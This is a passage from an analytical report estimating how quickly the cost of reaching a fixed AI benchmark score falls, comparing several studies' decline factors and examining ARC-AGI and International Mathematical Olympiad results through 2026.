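| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in the 21 months between the first row and the last, or 27-fold a year. The fitted line gives 40-fold a year. The two figures differ because the price fell unevenly. It dropped from $6.00 to $0.13 in under eleven weeks, then hardly moved for seven months.

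Short records produce the most extreme factors. Epoch AI's figure of 900 appears to come from the price of GPT-4o's score on the same benchmark, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 between May and December 2024. The figure extrapolates that 63-fold fall over seven months to a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

The estimate also depends on how the line is fitted. WeirdML's operators ran all their models in mid-2025, dated each result by the model's release, and found the lowest cost per task for each score in every month since mid-2023. A standard regression, which treats the prices as noisy and the dates as exact, gave a halving time of 2.4 months, or a factor of about 33 a year. When they treated the dates as noisy instead, the halving time was 1.7 months, or a factor of about 150. Their preferred compromise was two months, or a factor of 64. On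 Aider Polyglot, where they had only about a year of results, the same choice moved the factor from about 30 to over 3,000.

Gundlach and colleagues avoid relying on a handful of record-low prices by putting models with different scores into one regression:

log(cost of the benchmark run) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × log-odds of the score + *β*₂ × years

Here *β*₂ measures how cost changes over time among models with equal scores. This approach uses far more data, but it averages the rate across easy and hard scores, which may hide large differences between them.

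### The main estimates

The table below lists the yearly price falls from the regression for GPQA Diamond, the practice AIME and SWE-bench Verified, with their 90% intervals. The SWE-bench interval runs from 0.7 to 32, and a factor below 1 would mean the price rose. Gundlach and colleagues also report the factors that Erol and colleagues found for cost-of-pass. These were 24.5 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 3.2 on the 2024 AIME, an almost eightfold difference between two mathematics tests in the same study.

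In February 2026, Denain roughly estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In the newest large estimate, from that September, Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost falls by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In their summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

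| Source | What it prices | Period | Annual decline factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens, six benchmarks | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost-of-pass, MATH-500 | To early 2025 | 24.5 |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost-of-pass, AIME 2024 | To early 2025 | 3.2 |
| WeirdML's operators | Cost per task, machine-learning code | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | 64 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run, GPQA Diamond | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) |
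| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run, practice AIME | April 2024 to November 2025 | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run, SWE-bench Verified | April 2024 to November 2025 | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) |
| Epoch AI (Denain) | A given capability, rough overall judgement | To early 2026 | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cost per question, five benchmarks | 2023 to September 2026 | 13 |

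Apart from Epoch AI's early range, most of these factors are between 3 and 25. A forecaster still has to choose among them, and the choice matters because over two years a factor of 3 cuts the price ninefold, while a factor of 25 cuts it 625-fold.

### Tokens or tasks

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate covers the price per token, while most of the others cover the cost of answering a question or finishing a task. These can fall at very different rates. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the new model generates five times as many, the cost per task only halves. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their factors are so much lower than Epoch AI's.

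Token use can also fall. On FrontierMath, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million in December. Denain estimates that the cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall per year.

The cost of a demonstration is measured per task, so the factor applied to it should also be for cost per task.

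Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked for a fall in the quality-adjusted price per completed task and couldn't establish one. This is weak evidence against the faster estimates because Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. The data also covered 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's newer dataset.

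### New scores get cheaper fastest

Gundlach and colleagues also grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores and tracked the lowest price in each group. That price fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest-scoring group.

Most high scores are also recent, and a score's age may matter more than its level. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a performance level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it. Two years later, the rate is only 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. The first model to reach a score is also usually a large one built to be the best available, so it is rarely the cheapest way to get that score.

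If the rate slows evenly between those two figures, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. A constant factor of 13 would overestimate the price throughout the first two years and overestimate how fast it falls after that.

The price of an individual score can fall much faster than the average. Roodman and Bye estimate that a 75% score on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question in January 2025. (They call the model o3, but it was probably o3-mini, since OpenAI didn't release o3 until that April.) Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score for $0.0004 a question. They estimate that the price fell 725-fold, which is about 80-fold a year.

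The period covered probably explains less of the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that prices fell unusually fast in the first years of the market, before their data begin. But Roodman and Bye found rougher evidence that their 13-fold rate goes back to November 2021.

### When the score falls faster than the skill

A cheap new model can match an old model's benchmark score without matching its ability on other work. Its developer may have trained it on problems very similar to the benchmark's, or the benchmark questions may have leaked into its training data (contamination). The price of the score then falls faster than the price of the ability the score is supposed to measure. Denain thinks Epoch AI's 2025 figures are unusually vulnerable to this.

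To test for contamination, Zhu combined results from 64 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Ten of the benchmarks link older models to newer ones, and Zhu could test nine of them. On six, models from different years scored differently even when their overall capability was the same, which is consistent with contamination. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year under the calculation most sensitive to their removal.

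That correction may not be the same size for the price of a single score, but it suggests using a lower factor when the forecast is about real work. The unadjusted factor is right for a question about the benchmark itself, such as when a model will score 80% for under $1 a task, because a model tuned to the benchmark would count.

### Why list prices fall so slowly

Trends in list prices are very different from the estimates above. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) fitted price trends to 62 models released since 2020 without holding quality fixed. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, so prices fell by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. For flagship models the halving time was 3.59 years, but the trend explained only 3% of the variation in price.

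These figures describe what a company charges for its current flagship or economy model. Each new flagship is usually better than the last, so a buyer can get more for the same price. Du also sorted models into tiers partly by price, so a model that becomes cheap enough counts in a lower tier, which makes the fall in price look smaller.

The price of an individual model changes little. Zhu followed individual models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that their list prices fell about 7% a year. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that closed models changed price in only 4.8% of the months they were on sale. The model behind a costly demonstration is therefore unlikely to become cheap, but a different model, probably a smaller one, will offer the same score for less.

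This also makes the price fall in jumps. Half of the decline in Zhu's main index came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The date at which a smooth trend line crosses a particular price can therefore easily be several months off.

Both studies also estimated how fast prices fall across the whole market when quality is held fixed. Zhang and colleagues estimated a fall of about 70% a year, a factor of 3.3. Zhu's main estimate is a factor of 1.7, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.4. These estimates are lower partly because they include models that no cost-conscious buyer would choose. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model instead of only those on the cost-score frontier, their GPQA Diamond factor fell from 5.3 to 3.8.

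Averaging is only part of the explanation. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above each of two fixed capability levels, the median and the top quarter of models on sale in January 2025. The price per token fell only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year. Both levels were far from new records even then, so the slow rates fit the pattern of prices falling more slowly once a capability is no longer new.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

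To separate the causes of falling prices, Gundlach and colleagues compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them. A fall in open-weight prices should therefore mostly reflect better technology, and any extra fall in closed-model prices probably reflects shrinking profit margins.

On the cost-score frontier, the price of a given score from open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on the practice AIME. Gundlach and colleagues divided these rates by the yearly improvement in hardware, which left about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year for algorithms. The competition row below is the fall for all models divided by the fall for open-weight ones.

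| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Practice AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The hardware figure assumes that the cost of a given amount of computation falls 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. Gundlach and colleagues cite Epoch AI work for this, but its title refers to performance per dollar improving by 30% a year, a factor of only 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic factor slightly, to about 3.5.

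The algorithmic factor is much less certain. For GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval after the hardware adjustment runs from 1.5 to 6.8. Among all open-weight models, including those off the frontier, prices fell only 1.2-fold a year before any adjustment, and the interval is wide enough to include no fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues had earlier found an average of about 12 by tracking the cheapest open-weight models in fixed score bands, but only 3 to 4 with a regression. About 3 a year is a reasonable central figure for algorithms, though it could be off by a factor of two or more.

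Newer chips may also help agents more than the hardware figure implies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The finding is about capacity, not price, and buyers gain only if the new chips don't cost proportionately more.

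### How the same answer takes less computation

The computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, which are the adjustable numbers the model uses to produce that token. A model with a tenth as many active parameters therefore needs about a tenth of the computation per token.

Distillation is one way to make a smaller model good enough. A developer has a large model solve many problems and write out its working, then trains a small model to imitate it. The small model can reach a level that would have been hard to reach by discovering good reasoning on its own. Once an expensive model can solve a class of problems, it can therefore produce the training material for a cheaper model, which can then replace it sooner. Outsiders may have to wait for a cheaper model if the developer keeps the expensive one and its working private.

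Developers can also build a model as a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only a few of its specialised parts. According to Du, one DeepSeek model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This cuts the computation about eighteenfold compared with using them all.

Developers can also lower the cost by training reasoning models to be more concise, since these models often write far more working than they need. Denain says Anthropic did this between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. The fall from 43 million to 5 million tokens on FrontierMath shows how large the savings can be, although a more capable model may have needed fewer steps.

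The remaining savings come from serving the same model more cheaply. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than producing them one at a time. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer digits, so they take up less memory. Other methods compress the data that a model stores about earlier tokens and uses to generate new ones.

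These savings multiply. If distillation makes each token three times cheaper, better serving makes it another 1.5 times cheaper, and the model writes half as many tokens, the cost per task falls ninefold without a new chip.

### Competition can only remove a margin once

Some of the fall in price has little to do with the cost of running a model. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 entered the market at $0.55 per million input tokens, when o1 cost $15. Du takes this as a sign that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power. R1 may also have been much cheaper to run, so the 27-fold gap doesn't measure OpenAI's margin. But OpenAI would have found it hard to keep charging $15 for similar results.

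Competition can't push a price much lower once it is close to the cost of running the model. A forecaster who extends a past decline that included a large cut in margins will therefore overestimate how fast prices will fall. In the practice AIME data, removing the competition factor of 2.5 lowers the annual decline factor from 11.7 to 4.7.

This matters most for a new record whose price includes a large premium. The premium could disappear within months of a competitor matching the score, but that drop can happen only once. This may partly explain why Roodman and Bye found that prices fell quickly at first and more slowly later.

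### What could slow the fall

Computing capacity is scarce in late 2026. Epoch AI wrote in November that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Providers that can sell all their capacity have less reason to cut prices, and the cost of renting chips may stop falling or even rise.

More expensive memory could have a similar effect. A model's parameters have to sit in fast memory, and the chip reads them as it produces tokens, so higher memory prices raise the cost of serving large models in particular and give developers another reason to shrink them.

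The breakdown of causes gives a rough idea of how much scarcity could matter. If hardware stopped getting cheaper for a year, the factor for GPQA Diamond would fall from 5.3 to 3.7. If competition also stopped lowering prices, it would be 3.2. If the cost of chips then rose by half, it would be about 2.1. Chip costs would have to triple in a year to cancel the gain from algorithms.

The algorithmic gains may slow as well. Denain expects that models below some size won't have strong general abilities, however well developers distil them, and notes that heavily distilled models already tend to be more brittle. Reasoning can't keep getting shorter indefinitely either, since some problems need many steps.

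There is some evidence that the price decline slowed in 2026. The central estimate from Zhu's main index is a rise of about 5% between January and July, with an interval from a fall of 17% to a rise of 32%. But that index covers the whole market and prices tokens instead of tasks. It also ends before August, so it misses models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731.

The lowest price of reaching a recent score was probably still falling quickly in mid-2026, even if the market as a whole had paused. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold average includes data from 2026, and their example of GPT-5.6 Luna is from that summer. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post by a software consultancy, used Artificial Analysis' costs per task to estimate that a given capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier and that the decline was accelerating. Scarce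 chips are a good reason to be more cautious about 2027, but not to assume that the decline has ended.

### Low, middle and high factors

For cost per task at a fixed score, reasonable values as of December 2026 are 3, 10 and 30.

| Case | Annual decline factor | Halving time | Cost of a $100 task after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 7.6 months | $33 |
| Middle | 10 | 3.6 months | $10 |
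| High | 30 | 2.4 months | $3.33 |

The low factor is about how much the price would fall from algorithms alone, without hardware or competition. It is also close to Erol and colleagues' result for AIME and to the market-wide fall that Zhang and colleagues found. A factor below 2 would be too pessimistic for most forecasts of this kind, because estimates that low mostly cover average prices or capabilities that were already common.

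The middle factor is near the top of Denain's range and a little below Roodman and Bye's 13. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, where answers are easy to check and developers have strong reasons to improve. Rounding down is sensible because there is much less evidence for long agent tasks, and the SWE-bench interval is too wide to settle the question.

The high factor matches CatalystNeuro's figure and the fall in price for the highest GPQA Diamond scores. It is also close to the 37-fold first-year fall implied by Roodman and Bye's rates. The price of a high ARC-AGI-1 score fell far faster after the o3 preview, so the high factor isn't an upper limit. But prices have rarely kept falling 30-fold a year for several years, so the high factor is safest for the first year or so after a record.

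A forecaster should lean towards the high factor when the score is new, the answers are easy to check and several companies are competing to match it. The low factor suits older scores, long agent tasks and questions about real work. Both factors apply only to the cost of inference, not to the cost of human checking.

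## What followed the costly ARC-AGI results

The o3 preview's ARC-AGI-1 result is a good check on these factors because ARC Prize has kept testing new models on the same unpublished puzzles and publishing what the runs cost. It has also launched two harder tests, on which expensive systems set records and much cheaper ones followed within months. Prices fell much faster on these tests than on most other benchmarks, so a forecaster has to ask how much of that speed was specific to ARC.

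### What the three tests ask of a system

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is correct. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) note in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that most of these puzzles need only one or two reasoning steps and that a system with enough computation can find many of the rules by brute-force search.

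ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the same format but is harder to solve with that kind of search. Its puzzles combine several steps, each dependent on the previous result, and some rules change with the context. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A system has to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning before it can plan.

ARC Prize divides the tasks in each test into public, semi-private and fully private sets. Anyone can study or train on the public tasks. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, so those tasks have passed through the companies' servers. Only offline contest entries run on the fully private tasks.

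### ARC-AGI-1 from $4,560 to two cents

When ARC Prize published the 87.5% result in December 2024, its co-founder François Chollet acknowledged that o3 was still far more expensive than a person. But he wrote that "cost-performance will likely improve quite dramatically over the next few months and years", and advised readers to plan for such systems to compete with human work fairly soon.

The first follow-up seemed to contradict this. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got about 30 of those right (82%).

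The released o3 was a different model from the preview, with less inference compute and no direct training on ARC puzzles. It was also smaller, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Its low score was a good reason not to expect the preview's abilities in the next product. It was much weaker evidence of when another model would reach 87.5% cheaply, which several later did.

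| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Fall in price since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 392-fold |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 2,400-fold |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | 228,000-fold |

The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro and Opus 4.6 come from Vahdati and colleagues, and those in the last row come from ARC Prize. The final ratio is approximate because the two-cent price is rounded from somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5 cents. If the $4,560 estimate is right, the price fell by a factor of between about 180,000 and 300,000.

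Opus 4.6 appears to be the first system with a verified score of at least 87.5% for less than $5, ARC Prize's estimate of what a person would charge. Anthropic launched it in early February 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks*, 2026). The price took about thirteen and a half months to fall below ARC Prize's estimate for a person.

Chollet was right, although "a fairly short timeline" was vague enough that three years might also have counted. Forecasts based on the annual decline factors in the previous section would have been too late. Starting from $4,560, a factor of 10 puts the $5 price in December 2027, and a factor of 30 puts it in December 2026, which is still ten months late.

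### Fewer samples or cheaper reasoning

A 228,000-fold fall in 19 months equals about 2,100-fold a year, far above any estimate for other benchmarks. The fall was so steep partly because the starting price was so high. Vahdati and colleagues say that the 390-fold fall in the first year largely reflects less parallel sampling.

The preview's cheaper run supports them. With six samples per puzzle, it scored 75.7% at $27 a task. Going from $4,560 to $27 is a 170-fold reduction, and going from $27 to GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 is only another 2.3-fold, so nearly all of the first year's fall in cost came from dropping the extra samples. But the preview couldn't reach 87.5% with six samples, so OpenAI had to build a better model before it could stop paying for the other thousand or so.

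Sampling explains much less of the later fall in price. From the $27 run to July 2026, the price fell 1,350-fold, or about 88-fold a year. The price of a 75.7% score probably fell even more, because DeepSeek's model scored 13 points higher than the $27 run.

Roodman and Bye's slowing rates of price decline for a new score imply that the price would fall about 175-fold in 19 months. The price of solving these puzzles fell by a factor about eight times as large. Given the rounding of DeepSeek's price and ARC Prize's initial estimate of $20 for the smaller run, that ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 10. Some of the excess probably comes from the unusual attention that ARC receives.

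The very high price of solving the last dozen or so puzzles was likely to fall sharply once a model could solve them in a few tries.

### ARC-AGI-2 within two years

At first, forecasters had no useful price to extrapolate for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that describes the test, reports a best score of 3.0% as of May 2025, about two months after the test's release, and treats anything under 5% as noise. The released o3 scored 2.9% at medium effort and cost $2.52 a task, so dividing its cost by its score would not have given a meaningful figure.

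The table shows some of the main results since then.

| Date | System | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Winner of the 2025 offline contest | Private | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Semi-private | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Semi-private | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Semi-private | 61.4% | $0.04 |
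| December 2026 | Winner of the 2026 offline contest | Private | 91.25% | about $0.21 |

The price of a score above 54% fell 393-fold in under eight months, from GPT-5.2 Pro to DeepSeek, but this comparison again starts from an unnecessarily expensive run. The ordinary version of GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90, and on 120 tasks a difference of 1.3 points could easily be chance. Starting from $1.90, the price fell about 48-fold, which is still very fast.

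The best scores also became cheap. In February 2026 a score of about 85% cost $13.62 a task at Google's prices. In December, four teams passed 85% in the offline contest, where the whole computing budget comes to about 21 cents a task, a 65-fold reduction in ten months. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, according to Faisal. The comparison is inexact because the February and December scores come from different sets of puzzles and Google's price includes whatever margin it charges.

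Comparing the two contest winners avoids the second problem. The best private score rose from 24% to 91.25% in about a year, with roughly the same budget per task.

Some of the methods are known from another leading entry. Frieder started with a Chinese open-weight model of 176 billion parameters, far too large to run comfortably on four modest graphics chips. Frieder then removed some of the model's specialised parts, stored the rest using about three bits per number, and used distillation to limit the damage. Frieder also used speculative decoding, with a drafting model trained on the agents' earlier work.

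The 21 cents excludes this preparation and the cost of training the original model. An offline team could start from an open model that someone else had paid for, and the open models available a year earlier were much weaker. The contest result therefore depended on progress across the field as well as on the teams' own work.

### ARC-AGI-3 on a single graphics card

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose before there was much reason to look at prices. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra set its records in September, and the results of the offline contest came out three months later.

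| System | Date | Games | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | Semi-private | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | September 2026 | Semi-private | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Tufa Labs, contest winner | December 2026 | Final contest ranking | 72.56% | about $45 |
| Frieder's entry | December 2026 | Contest's public leaderboard | 75.56% | about $45 |

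The $45 is a rough figure. Each entry could use one graphics card for nine hours, and the figure assumes that the card rents for $5 an hour. The cheapest Astra run to score at least 72% cost $17,332, so the price of that score seems to have fallen nearly 400-fold in three months.

That ratio is much weaker evidence than the ratios for the grid puzzles. Astra played the semi-private games, while the final contest ranking is probably based on the fully private ones, and the two sets may not be equally hard. A third set, the public demonstration games, is easier by design. ARC Prize reported in June that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.4% on the semi-private ones.

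The offline teams could also build any harness they liked. Frieder's agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which they could consult after the model's memory had filled up. Comparing such an entry with Astra's 62.7% is therefore unfair to Astra. The 99.9% run is the better comparison, and no offline entry has come close to it. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

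### Practice on ARC puzzles

Prices may have fallen because developers trained their models on puzzles like these. *ARC Prize 2025* notes that four major laboratories now report ARC scores when they release new models, which gives them a reason to do such training.

ARC Prize's 2025 results include some direct evidence that one model's training data contained ARC puzzles. ARC Prize sends the grids to models as digits and doesn't tell them which colour each digit represents, but this model used the correct colours anyway. The Decoder attributed the rise in scores to this sort of training in its headline, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

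Training on a benchmark's type of puzzle can make a score on it very cheap. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only ARC puzzles. The whole run cost 67 cents, which is less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 public evaluation puzzles and a tenth of what DeepSeek's model costs per task. But Vakde's model can't write a sentence or fix a bug, and it scores only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

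OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles. Such training therefore helped at the start of the price series as well as at the end, and it can explain the fall in price only to the extent that later developers did more of it or did it better. The released o3's lower scores don't show how much this training mattered, because that model was also smaller and had less compute.

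Practice on old puzzles also doesn't easily explain how quickly scores rose on new kinds of test. ARC-AGI-2 was meant to resist the methods that had worked on ARC-AGI-1, yet top systems went from 3% to 84.6% in about nine months. ARC-AGI-3 has a different format, and the best score rose from under 1% to 99.9% between May and September 2026. Developers could practise on the public games, but a system that had only memorised those would have done poorly on the hidden ones.

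Practice on the general format could still help. After Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, The Decoder suggested that Anthropic, which hadn't explained the improvement, might have used data and reinforcement learning aimed at this type of problem. The Decoder also reported smaller gains on independent tests.

### Prize money and fame

ARC Prize is unusual in paying people to achieve high scores at low cost. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a total prize pool of $2 million for 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* assigns $700,000 of it to the grid puzzles and sets a target of 85% within the contest's computing limits. Winners must publish their code, so each year's teams can build on the previous year's work.

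The number of teams grew from 1,455 in 2025 to 8,466 across the two contests in 2026, according to Faisal. Chen won about $450,000, including prizes for a paper. Expensive results in fields such as protein design or contract law don't have a comparable number of people trying to reproduce them on a rented graphics card.

Prize money explains the offline results much better than it explains the commercial ones. DeepSeek's model wasn't a contest entry, and its price applies to any task a customer sends it. The company had good reason to make tokens cheap even without ARC Prize. The publicity from a high ARC score may have mattered more for commercial models, but nobody has measured its effect.

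The prize, the publicity and the practice are all reasons to think that ARC's price fell unusually fast, and so is the choice of case. ARC is the best-documented example partly because it is famous, and its fame probably sped up the fall in price. A forecaster who applied ARC's rate of 88-fold a year to an obscure benchmark would expect cheap systems much too soon. The comparison with Roodman and Bye's rates suggests dividing a fall of this size by 5 to 10.

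### Whether the cheap systems are as capable

Nobody outside OpenAI can run the o3 preview to test directly whether a two-cent model matches it on other work. The nearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-2. In December 2024, ARC Prize's early tests suggested that o3 might score under 30% on the new puzzles even with a high compute budget. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% at four cents a task. The cheap model is therefore probably better than the preview at grid puzzles in general, although DeepSeek had more than a year to study the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

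Cheap models do much worse when the format changes. The table shows scores from ARC Prize's list of results for autumn 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

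Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on both sets of grid puzzles, but Sonnet scores 28 times as high on the games. Someone who saw only the puzzle scores in the first two columns would think the models were about equally capable.

The harness may account for some of the gap, since the list doesn't show which harness produced each score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter. OpenAI's changes to the harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. But tripling Inkling's score would still leave it below 8%, so the harness is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

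The offline contest complicates this picture, because its entrants scored above 70% with models that fit on one graphics card. They spent months working on one type of game, and Frieder's work included reinforcement learning on the agents' own attempts. A forecast of what a determined team can do cheaply on a single well-defined task should give that result a lot of weight. The 5.81% that DeepSeek's model scored in October is a better guide to what an ordinary customer will get from a cheap general model on an unfamiliar task.

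## Other costly demonstrations and whether cheap use followed

Few benchmarks have a price record as complete as ARC's. For most other costly demonstrations, a forecaster has to compare the first result with a later, cheaper one from other people, often on different problems. Olympiad mathematics has the longest series of such comparisons.

### Olympiad mathematics, from three days to a few cents

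Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six and finished one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal mathematical language. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others, according to a DeepMind statement that Willison quotes.

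Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, put AlphaProof's computation at 500 TPU-days per problem, or one of Google's AI chips running for 500 days. Assuming a chip rents for $1 to $4 an hour, each problem cost $12,000 to $48,000, which is only a rough starting price.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think both reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with full marks on five of the six problems. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit, but neither company published a cost. *MathArena* (2025) describes tests in which models then available to the public scored below 40% on the same exam.

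That gap was partly due to harness and budget. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, cite a 2025 system that reached gold level by having publicly available models check and revise their own proofs. The gold medals mainly showed that models had become more reliable on problems they could often solve already. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* points out that the five solved problems were easy to medium by Olympiad standards, while the sixth was one of the hardest since 2000.

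The closest match to the 2025 result came ten months later, in May 2026. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presented SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. SU-01 scored 35 points on the 2025 exam, the same as the two gold-medal systems. It needed extra inference compute to reach that score, since its direct answers reached only bronze level. The 2025 problems had been public for months, but SU-01 also scored 35 on the 2026 USA Olympiad, ten points above the gold line.

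AI systems attempted the 2026 IMO at a wider range of costs. Moshkov and colleagues entered a system built on Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the official graders marked its proofs. Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran eight models on the same problems and had other AI models mark the proofs (*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*). The gold cutoff was 29 points.

| System | Score out of 42 | Graders | Cost of all six problems |
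|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra system | 30 | Official | about $24,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | AI models | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | AI models | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 35 | AI models | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 30 | AI models | $0.12 |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 21 | AI models | $2.39 |

The $24,000 estimate is based on an assumed price of $5 for each of the 4,800 GPU-hours that the Nemotron system used. The system generated 2.31 billion tokens, about 70% of them after it had found the six proofs that the team submitted. Its gold was expensive, even though a perfect score was achieved cheaply the same summer, because getting a weaker model to gold level took hundreds of attempts at each problem.

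Sol's run of the exam cost $3.23, or 54 cents a problem, which is 22,000 to 89,000 times less than the estimate for AlphaProof two years earlier. That exaggerates the fall, because Cline kept each model's best score on every problem from several attempts but counted the price of only one run. If Sol needed ten attempts at each problem, the price fell about 50- to 90-fold a year. This is similar to the rate on ARC-AGI-1 measured from the o3 preview's cheaper run, and it probably has a similar cause. AlphaProof had to search through a huge number of formal proof steps, while later models could often write a proof directly.

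DeepSeek's 12-cent gold is much less secure than Sol's result. Moshkov and colleagues found that AI graders gave their system about 32 points, while official graders gave it 30, and all of the difference came from Problems 3 and 6. DeepSeek's model got five of its 30 points on those two problems. A two-point correction would leave it with 28, just below gold. It also fully solved only three problems, while the Nemotron system fully solved four.

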